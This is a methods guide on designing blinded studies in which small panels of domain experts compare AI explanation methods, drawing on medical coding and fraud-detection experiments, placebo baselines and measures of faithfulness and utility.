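# How to compare AI explanation methods in blinded studies with a few domain experts

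## What expert studies of explanations measure and why they are rare

An explanation method produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, such as a highlighted passage, a list of influential features or a few sentences of justification. Developers offer these accounts so that people who work with a model can check its outputs and overrule bad ones. Dozens of methods exist, they can disagree about the same output, and a hospital or bank that wants to use one has to choose. The natural way to choose is to test the methods with the professionals who will use them, but few researchers do this.

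One example of this choice comes from medical coding, in which hospitals translate the free text of patient records into codes from the International Classification of Diseases for purposes such as billing and auditing. Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, trained a language model to predict these codes from long documents. The median hospital discharge summary in their data had 1,430 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the median chart in a second collection had 4,043. They had two methods for finding the passages behind a prediction, an older one and a new one of their own, and needed to know which found better passages.

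So they asked two clinicians to mark text fragments as informative or uninformative for making a diagnosis, without knowing where each fragment came from. Each clinician received 400 ten-token fragments from each method, each paired with the diagnosis it was meant to explain, and another 400 picked at random. The first clinician marked 72 of the new method's fragments as informative, 41 of the older method's and 7 of the random ones. The second marked 75, 45 and 10.

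The new method won by a factor of about 1.7, but both clinicians found more than four fifths of its fragments uninformative. There are at least two possible reasons. The method may often have pointed at the wrong text, or it may have correctly pointed at text that drove the model's prediction but that no clinician would count as evidence. The ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it is not obvious what the method was better at.

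### The main kinds of explanation method

Most of the explanation methods that researchers have tested on experts are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations, and 37 of those studies used attributions.

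Attention weights give the text attributions that need the least extra computation, because a model already calculates the weights while processing a document. In the coding models examined in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), every token gets a weight for every diagnosis code, and the weight sets how much that token contributes to the model's internal summary of the record for that code. The explanation highlights the tokens with the largest weights.

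Masking methods hide parts of a text and measure how much the model's prediction changes. Stremmel and colleagues' procedure hides each ten-token block with a probability of 0.1, runs the model, and repeats this many times. A block's score is the difference between the average change in the prediction when the block was hidden and the average change when it was not. The older method in their comparison hides one block at a time and uses a second language model to vary the words around it. It took almost 18 hours per discharge summary, while their procedure took less than one hour.

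LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one input, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on those copies, and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others.

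A written rationale is an explanation in words, or a set of quotations that support the output. The model itself or a separate language model may write it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues for caution with such rationales because training on human text rewards language models for answers that sound human, and so for explanations that sound right.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

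Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation method with real users doing their real task, such as doctors diagnosing, coders coding, or fraud analysts deciding which payments to block. It measures whether they do the task better, for instance by catching more of the model's errors. A shortened version of the task still counts, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations by human colleagues as a baseline. This level of evaluation takes the most resources because it requires highly trained people's time, and it gives direct evidence about the one application it covers.

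Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or name the change to the input that would alter the output. Researchers can recruit hundreds of participants and control almost everything. They learn how people in general understand a type of explanation, but may learn little about whether a coder will code better with it.

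Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations with a formula instead of human participants, so it needs only computing time. The formula measures a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach is most appropriate when human experiments have already validated that kind of model, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

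Stremmel and colleagues' test sits awkwardly between the first two levels. The judges were experts, but nobody assigns diagnosis codes from ten-token scraps.

Cheaper evaluations could replace some expert studies if they predicted the same results. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested part of this by checking whether more correct explanations help people predict an AI's output. They showed 200 people heat maps laid over artificial time series and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each series. The researchers had built the classifier, so they knew which stretch of each series decided its class and could set the heat map's overlap with that stretch to 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%. Lowering the overlap to 55% made no further difference, and the data were inconclusive on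 whether 85% was worse than 100%. Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

A method that beats its rival by a few points on a functional score may therefore be no more helpful to users. It is unclear how far this applies to experts, because Baer and colleagues chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless, whereas a clinician reading a record has a lot of relevant knowledge. They also cite a comparison of three heat-map methods for photographs, in which the best method depended on whether the methods were judged by participants' own ratings, their measured performance or the functional scores.

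### Plausibility, faithfulness and utility

Plausibility, faithfulness and utility are often confused, but each needs its own test. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Neither guarantees utility, which is how much an explanation improves the user's decisions, speed or error detection.

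Medical coding offers a clear example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Li and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model, Google's Gemini 2-Flash, to find the passages in a patient's record that supported each assigned code. Gemini's choices were similar enough to the passages medical professionals had marked that the team used Gemini's choices as training material. But they would not explain why a coding model had assigned a code, because Gemini had no access to that model's computations and would have picked the same text for a code assigned at random. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a test based on the same reasoning, which holds that an explanation explains nothing about a model if it stays the same after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers.

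A clinician shown Gemini's passages would probably approve of them. **An expert's approval of a highlight does not show that the model used it.** Jacovi and Goldberg argue that more expertise does not help, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Automatic scoring against human-marked evidence has the same limitation. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) found that the best coding model's highlights shared at least one token with the human-marked evidence in roughly 80% of test cases, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Such scores also depend on how thoroughly the humans marked the evidence. Li and colleagues' annotators marked about 36 passages per record, compared with 14 in the older dataset that most such work relies on. In that older dataset, a highlight on a second,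 equally good mention of a disease could count as a miss.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the maps that highlight words and distrust those that highlight punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet none of the maps would accurately describe the model. The case is fictional and extreme, but it shows that better decisions by users don't prove the explanations were true.

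Experts can like an explanation that doesn't help them. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Across the review, 20 of the 22 studies that measured perceived clinical usefulness reported a positive result. Only six studies tested safety explicitly, for instance by slipping in cases that the model had got wrong, and two of those six reported a positive result. In one of the others, clinicians followed 86% of the model's deliberately incorrect predictions.

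Faithfulness calls for experiments on the model. The usual ones delete or isolate the highlighted text. Write $x$ for the full record, $r$ for the highlighted part, $f$ for the model and $P$ for a measure of its performance, such as precision. Li and colleagues then use

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(f(x)) - P(f(r)), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = P(f(x)) - P(f(x \setminus r)).$$

Suppose a model's precision is 0.80 on full records, 0.75 on the highlights alone and 0.30 on everything else. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.80 to 0.75, which is 0.05, and comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.80 to 0.30, which is 0.50. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are both good signs, because they mean the model does almost as well with only the highlights and badly without them.

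The results of these measures can change with how researchers alter the text, and a deletion test favors methods that chose their passages by deletion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different proxies for it rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Still, an imperfect test of the model is better than an expert's impression for finding out what the model did, so the expert's time is better spent on plausibility and utility.

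### How often researchers ask people, and which people

The most-quoted figure on how rarely explanations are tested with people comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They used a second search to narrow these to papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people. Three people scored each of the remaining 253 by hand. Sixteen were off topic, 109 contained no human evaluation, and 128 contained one, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

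That percentage is a lower bound. The second search matched words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study". It therefore missed papers whose abstracts mention a "user study" and use none of the other phrases, as well as papers that report their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

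Other counts suggest that the error is large. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper calling for better user studies, analysed 607 explainability papers that included a user study, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of them, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. On a sample of 25 answers, the language model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time. The true share for that community is probably closer to about one paper in ten than to one in 140, which is still small given that explanations are meant for people.

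Not all of the existing studies are relevant to expert users, either. Many of the papers in Suh and colleagues' set recruited students, some had only two or three domain experts, and 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lack a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that they rarely reflect real users or applications. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model's reasons. The missing placebo matters because people tend to like being given reasons. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than none, and cites early evidence that empty explanations can satisfy them about as well as informative ones. A study that compares its method only with no explanation may therefore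 be measuring how much users like getting any explanation at all.

Researchers who recruit professionals usually recruit only a few. The studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had between 1 and 118 clinicians, with a median of 10, and 65% had ten or fewer. The review automatically rated any study with fewer than ten at high risk of bias. This rating is a reasonable warning about generalising to other clinicians, but it is the same for a careful study with six experts as for a careless one, and in many specialties researchers won't be able to recruit more than six.

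One unusual participant has little effect on a study of 200 but supplies half the evidence in a panel of two. Long documents add to the problem because experts have time to read fewer of them in full, and showing fragments instead removes the context in which experts would normally judge them. Most explainability papers also propose a new method, so whoever runs the comparison usually has their own method in it and an interest in the result. Suh and colleagues found papers that compared the proposed method with explanations containing grammatical errors or logical flaws.

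The advantage can be much subtler. Stremmel and colleagues matched their two methods on fragment length and on the number of times each fragment was hidden. But they set their own method's masking probability after a trial with a clinical reviewer, while for the older method they used the surrounding context size its inventors recommended. Hiding the source of each fragment from the two clinicians could not remove any advantage this gave their own method.

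## Choosing the task, the comparison conditions and the outcome

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher has to decide what the experts will do, what they will see in each condition and which measurement will count as success. These decisions can change the result. Two studies of fraud detection used the same three analysts and the same explanation methods, but the second team changed the mix of cases and the measure of success, among other things, and came to quite different conclusions.

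### Five tasks and what they measure

The quickest task is to rate one explanation at a time. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked fraud analysts how much they agreed that each explanation covered the relevant information, sped up the decision and was useful for making it. Even ratings of usefulness like these measure plausibility, because the expert reports an impression and nobody checks whether the decision improved.

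Asking experts to choose between two explanations of the same output also measures plausibility. This can separate two methods that would both get four out of five on a rating scale, but it only ranks them. The clinicians in Stremmel and colleagues' study found even the better method's fragments poor, which a forced choice would not have shown.

Asking participants to predict the model's output measures how well they understand the model. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, gave this task to 36 computer science students. The students looked at a detector's decisions on one set of documents and predicted its decisions on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the second set again. They were instructed to predict the detector's decision, not who had written the text.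 Their accuracy fell from 74% to 64% after they saw explanations from LIME. SHAP and a third method, which produces if-then rules, made no significant difference.

If a medical coding model is usually right, a clinician can predict its output from medical knowledge alone and learn nothing from the explanation. A prediction task for experts therefore needs plenty of cases where the model is wrong, because those are the informative ones.

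A task in which experts make the real decision, such as approving a payment or assigning a diagnosis code, measures the utility of the explanations. The researcher needs a trustworthy correct answer for every case and has to give the experts the same information and options they have at work.

Asking participants to find a known model error measures the part of an explanation's utility that matters most for safety. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with forecasts of a household's electricity use. They made some forecasts unreliable by corrupting the recent consumption figures, then asked judges to sort reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. The judges spotted 30% of the corrupted cases without a written explanation and 15% with one. They correctly identified 95% of the sound cases without the explanation and 98% with it, so a study without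 corrupted cases would have missed the harm. The judges were language models standing in for people, so the result is a reason to include corrupted cases but only weak evidence about how experts would behave.

A task with a planted flaw also suits experts who audit language models. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) based a small audit on an earlier one by Marks and colleagues. They trained two text models, only one of them on data that included toxic comments. The auditor, again a language model, saw an input and the one to five internal features that mattered most to the model's response, and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate pieces.

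One or two features did not raise the simulated auditor's accuracy, and five raised it by 4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues calculated that three features already held nearly all the information an ideal auditor could use, so the simulated auditor left much of it unused. They could calculate this because they had planted the flaw and knew the right answer every time. The same design would work with human auditors, but each would need to judge several flawed and several clean models, because a single flawed model gives an auditor only one real discovery to make.

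### Two fraud studies with the same three analysts

Both fraud studies used past purchases from a large online merchant, where a model gives each purchase a risk score. The system automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and human analysts review the uncertain ones in between. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in the same display format for all three methods.

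Jesus and colleagues drew a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts approved or declined 200 purchases with the purchase data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 300 with each explanation method added to the data and score. Accuracy, the main outcome, was 62.0% with the data alone and 51.0% with the score, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With explanations it was between 56.5% and 59.7%. The score did cut the average decision time from about 60 seconds to 45.

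*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) made the experiment more like the analysts' real job. It used 500 purchases per arm and kept fraud at 15%, its actual share of the review band. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new arms showed explanations made of random or irrelevant features.

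They also replaced accuracy as the main outcome. Accuracy treats a $10 mistake like a $1,000 one, and a blocked customer like a successful thief. Their measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_i \left[\mathbf{1}(y_i=0,\hat{y}_i=1)(\beta+\delta\lambda) + \mathbf{1}(y_i=1,\hat{y}_i=0)\,\alpha\right] v_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(y_i=0)(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

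Here $v_i$ is the value of purchase $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if it was fraudulent, and $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the analyst declined it. $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A satisfied customer brings in future business worth $\lambda$ times the value of the purchase. If an analyst declines a legitimate purchase, the merchant loses the sale with probability $\beta$ and the customer's future business with probability $\delta$. Missed fraud costs $\alpha$ times the value of the purchase.

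The team set $\lambda=3$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$ from transaction data and conversations with the analysts. They list $\alpha$ as −3, but it must be +3 in the printed formula, because a negative value would make missed fraud reduce regret. With these values, blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80 and missing a $100 fraud costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and misses 7 frauds and blocks 10 legitimate purchases. The missed frauds cost $2,100 and the blocked purchases cost $800. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000, so regret is $2,900 / $34,000, or 8.5%. An escalated purchase counts as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes.

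| What the analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 time | 2024 accuracy | 2024 regret (PDR) | 2024 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and model score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
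| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the second study the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce regret. The team counted each escalation as ten minutes, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

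Adding explanations to the score improved neither regret nor accuracy. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret of any arm. The differences in regret were not statistically significant, but the pattern shows how accuracy can mislead when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, that analyst's regret under the team's formula would have been about 13%, worse than in any arm.

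### What could explain the different conclusions

Amarasinghe and colleagues say the first study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, report that the gain over the score alone, between 5.5 and 8.7 points, was not significant. The two studies therefore differ less on the added value of explanations than the second paper suggests. They differ more clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second.

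The share of fraud in the sample can change which condition is most accurate, even if analysts' error rates stay the same. In the first study, half the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts were most accurate with the data alone, catching 36% of frauds and wrongly declining 16% of legitimate purchases. At the same error rates but with a realistic 15% fraud, accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score alone and between 78% and 80% with the three explanation methods.

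This arithmetic can't explain why the score helped in the second study, because the score arm still trails the data-only arm after the correction. The analysts must have behaved differently. The longer 2022 preprint of the second study suggests that the fraud rate affected their expectations. People who are used to seeing little fraud may approve too much when half the cases are fraudulent. The option to escalate probably mattered less for accuracy, as the analysts used it on 6% of purchases at most. They had also taken part in a similar experiment before. The second team changed all these things at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

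A small study with a realistic fraud rate contains few frauds. A sample of 500 purchases with 15% fraud has about 75, compared with 150 in a sample of 300 where half are fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three real explanation methods. That gap would matter to the merchant if it were real, but with so few frauds per arm it could easily be due to chance. A researcher can include extra rare cases and reweight the results afterwards, as in the calculation above, but the experts may notice that these cases are unusually common and adjust their decisions.

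### Ratings and performance often disagree

In the second fraud study, the analysts answered the same questions after every decision. They said they were sure 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also rated the information available to them higher when they had an explanation. Yet their decisions were no better, and they escalated just as many purchases, although more certain analysts might be expected to escalate fewer. Ratings tended to rise as the experiment went on, so the fixed order of the arms may account for some of the increase.

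The first team asked its questions only after decisions made with explanations, so it could not have detected a rise in confidence. Asking the same questions in every arm takes a few seconds per case and makes it possible to compare confidence between arms.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a worse outcome from a study in which non-experts did a simplified version of matching papers to peer reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's score. Students in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment rated LIME the most useful of the three methods, but it was the only one that significantly impaired their predictions. The fraud preprint also cites Buçinca and colleagues (2020) and Hase and Bansal (2020),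 who found little or no relationship between people's opinions of explanations and more practical measures.

If the purpose is better decisions, ratings should not be the main outcome. Ratings and interviews are still useful because they can help explain a disappointing result. After the second fraud study, one analyst said they had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense to them, while another had carefully read and double-checked the explanations. At least some analysts seem to have checked more than they would have time for at work, which may explain part of the slowdown. The preprint recommends explicitly telling participants to treat test cases like any others.

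### Which arm answers which question

Experts usually see an explanation together with a prediction, and the prediction also affects the outcome. Each control arm rules out one other possible reason for an improvement.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model score against no model | Does the model's output help? |
| Score and explanation against score only | Does the explanation add anything? |
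| Explanation against placebo | Does the content matter, or just having something more to look at? |
| Explanation against simple baseline | Is the method better than a cheap rule? |
| Explanation against human-written explanation | How far does the method fall short of a colleague? |

The score-only arm is the one a study of explanations can least afford to omit. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of Lundberg and colleagues (2018), who asked five anaesthesiologists to anticipate dangerously low blood oxygen from recorded surgery data. The doctors did better with the system's prediction and a SHAP explanation than with neither. Write $A$ for their performance unaided, $B$ with the prediction alone and $C$ with both. Then

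$$C - A = (B - A) + (C - B).$$

The study measured $C - A$, the benefit of the whole system. The explanation's contribution is $C - B$. The study did not measure $B$, so that contribution could be positive, zero or negative.

In the second fraud study, the score alone saved 28 seconds per purchase and produced all of the gain in accuracy, while SHAP added 16 seconds back. Without the score-only arm, SHAP would have appeared to save 12 seconds per purchase and raise accuracy by 5 points.

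A simple baseline also protects against crediting a sophisticated method for something a simpler one does as well. In medical coding, the baseline could highlight every word in the record that also appears in the code's official description. The paper-matching study included a similar baseline, which highlighted passages in the candidate documents that resembled the submitted paper, without trying to explain the model. Participants did better with these highlights than with the model explanations or the score alone.

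If algorithm-generated explanations don't help people, a comparison condition with human-written explanations can help show why. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, with help from an AI. Algorithm-generated explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points, and explanations written by human experts changed it by about zero. If even an expert's explanation doesn't help, the problem is probably the task rather than the algorithm. Experts who write explanations for this condition shouldn't also judge them, which is a serious drawback when only a handful of experts are available.

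Every arm also leaves fewer documents and less time for the others. With two to ten experts, the score-only arm is the highest priority, followed by a placebo or simple baseline. The no-model arm matters less if the hospital or bank has already decided to use the model.

### Placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to an experiment by Langer and colleagues (1978). According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), the experiment found that people were more willing to comply with a request that came with a justification, even if the justification contained no meaningful information. The survey also relays a proposal to use such "placebic" explanations, instead of no explanation, as the baseline in studies of AI explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends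 using both baselines when comparing methods.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. According to *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the placebos raised trust and perceived understanding about as much as real explanations did, although the study was small. Later results vary more. In one experiment that *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews, placebos strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

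*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* also reports its own experiment, in which online workers solved chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves after mistakes. One group got no explanations, a second got placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got real explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The third group did significantly better than the placebo group on later puzzles without help. But the three groups were about equally satisfied, and the third group did not rate its explanations as more explanatory than the placebo group rated its own.

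The team predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation, but the experiment did not support this. They suspect the interface, which briefly blurred the screen whenever an explanation appeared. This interrupted the groups given real or placebo explanations, but not the group given none. That is a good practical reason to include a placebo arm, since placebos cause the same interruption and extra reading as real explanations.

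The second fraud study is the best test with experts so far. The analysts rated the information in the random and irrelevant arms far lower than in any other arm, but their decisions in those arms were about as good as with the real explanations. The real methods therefore looked more plausible to the analysts without being detectably more useful.

A good placebo should match the real explanation in everything except information about the model's reasons. The studies built theirs in several ways:

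- Random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues picked features at random from the model's full set and displayed them like real explanations. Some will be important by chance.
- Irrelevant features. The fraud team listed details that an analyst could verify but that had no correlation with fraud, such as the seconds in a timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. Each placebo showed six of them, with the colours for "suspicious" and "safe" assigned at random.
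- Swapped explanations. Lukassen and colleagues showed each judge an explanation written for a different case, which keeps the length, tone and format realistic.

Lukassen and colleagues' language-model judges became more confident with real explanations ($p = 0.002$). Their confidence also rose with swapped explanations, but the increase fell just short of significance ($p = 0.051$). Accuracy did not change in either condition. The team concludes that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the judges' confidence. This conclusion goes a little too far, because failing to find a difference between real and swapped explanations doesn't show that they had the same effect.

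Swapping also works badly for methods that give nearly the same explanation every time. In the first fraud study, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. A LIME explanation taken from another purchase would often be largely correct. Before using swapped explanations, a researcher should measure how much they overlap with the real ones.

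Placebo highlights for a medical record can't be borrowed from another patient, because the passages would not be in the record, so it is better to choose them from the same record. One option is to highlight random passages that match the real highlights in number, length, colour and rough position. If the real method selects whole phrases, the placebo should too, because experts could recognise a highlight that starts in the middle of a word as fake. Another option is to show the passages that the same method selected for a different diagnosis code in the same record. These look authentic, but related diagnoses share evidence, so the researcher has to choose codes that are medically far apart.

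Placebo explanations can improve accuracy by a surprising amount. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and randomly placed highlights raised it by 7. Without the random condition, researchers would have attributed the full 10 points to LIME.

### Working out first how much an explanation could help

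Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Possible causes include poor explanations and little room for people to improve. Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much people could improve before testing explanations on anyone.

Their method treats the task as a choice among actions $a$ when the true state $s$ is unknown, with a utility $u(a,s)$ for each combination. It then compares two ideal decision-makers. One knows only how common each state is and always takes the best single action. The other also sees the case $x$ and uses everything in it perfectly. The difference between their expected results is the most that better use of the case could achieve:

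$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\right]}_{R_X} - \underbrace{\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]}_{R_\varnothing}.$$

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none, and 0.5 for no biopsy. If half of all patients have records suggesting an 80% chance of disease, and the other half a 10% chance, then 45% have the disease overall. A doctor who ignores the records therefore does best by never ordering a biopsy, and scores 0.5. A doctor who reads the records perfectly orders a biopsy for the first half, scoring 0.8, and none for the second, scoring 0.5. The average is 0.65, so $\Delta$ is 0.15. With real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated $\Delta$ at about 0.12.

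This calculation does not include the explanation method. An explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction gives an ideal reader of both no new information, so it would not help such a reader. It can help real people only because they overlook or misjudge some of the information they have. It is reasonable to hope that an explanation would help a clinician who has ten minutes to read a 4,000-word chart.

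Next, the experts make decisions without explanations, and the researcher calculates the best result, $R_{A^H}$, that an ideal decision-maker could reach from those decisions alone. Explanations can add at most $R_X - R_{A^H}$. In the biopsy example, if an ideal decision-maker could score 0.63 from the doctors' decisions alone, explanations could add at most 0.02, which is too little to detect with any feasible panel of experts.

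Guo and colleagues checked this reasoning against experiments that other teams had already run. In the fake-review task, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, and explanations helped. In the product-review task, nearly all of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and explanations made almost no difference. These after-the-fact checks on two tasks show that the method gives sensible answers, but not yet that it predicts new results reliably.

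An easier check is to test whether an explanation contains any information about the right answer. Chen and Talwalkar describe training a separate model on what participants would see, including the explanation, and measuring how well it predicts the correct decision. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this check to the fraud task to see whether it would confirm the analysts' results, and it did. Chen and Talwalkar recommend it for deciding which methods to test with people, but not as a substitute for those tests, because the trained model does not imitate how people decide.

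With a small expert panel, a researcher can apply Guo and colleagues' proposal by running a pilot in which the experts work through some documents with the score but no explanations. If their results are already close to the best achievable, the researcher can pick harder documents or a different task before using the rest of the experts' time. Estimating the best achievable result requires correct answers for many cases and an agreed value for each kind of mistake. The estimate is rougher for long documents because no two are alike, so the researcher first has to group similar ones. The experts may also know things that are not in the record, such as how a particular hospital words its notes, in which case the best achievable result is higher than the estimate.

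## Choosing the experts, the documents and how much of each to show

Who counts as an expert depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To claim that highlights help hospital coders, the researcher needs people who currently code records. A cardiologist can judge whether a passage is good evidence of heart failure, but may not know whether it counts under the coding rules. Whatever the claim, the experts should currently do the task, work in the specialty the documents come from, and have had no part in building any of the methods.

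Using the wrong judges can hide most of the difference between two methods. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, asked two groups to judge snippets that two methods picked to support predicted diagnosis codes. Two people with no coding experience found 80% of one method's snippets informative and 57% of the other's. For six certified coders, the figures were 62% and 9%. Both groups rated the same method higher, but by a factor of 1.4 among the lay judges and almost 7 among the coders. A hospital that relied on the lay judges might have thought the weaker method was usable.

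All eight judges were internal annotators, and managers supervised each group to keep its judgements consistent. Outside experts who judge alone would be better, because employees may guess which method their company prefers, and a manager who resolves disagreements hides how much the experts differ.

The label "clinician" can also be too broad. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 clinicians about four ways of explaining a prediction that an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. Of the 32, 78% were nurses or nurse practitioners and 9% were physicians, so the results mostly describe nurses' preferences. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged answers to patients' questions about primary care, but the specialties they reported included pathology, radiology and surgery. One remedy is to tell experts to discard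 any item outside their own field, as *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) did with the scientists checking its collection of research ideas. With a small panel, it is more efficient to match documents to experts beforehand.

### Screening, training and paying the experts

Credentials are hard to check remotely. Hou and Wang required at least a bachelor's degree, yet one participant reported community college as their highest level of education. Bologna and colleagues hired their physicians through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and acknowledge that some credentials may have been outdated, overstated or false.

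A short test is a useful second check. For *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed people to check long summaries against their source texts. They tested nine freelancers on summaries in which half the clauses had been altered so that the source no longer supported them, and hired the six who judged at least 85% of the clauses correctly. On this kind of test, where guessing gives 50%, Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers scored 62% and freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%.

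A test can show which experts have misunderstood the task, even if a researcher with only four specialists will rarely turn one away. It should use items with a definite right answer, such as planted errors. If experts are instead tested on which explanations are good, the test will select those who share the researcher's taste.

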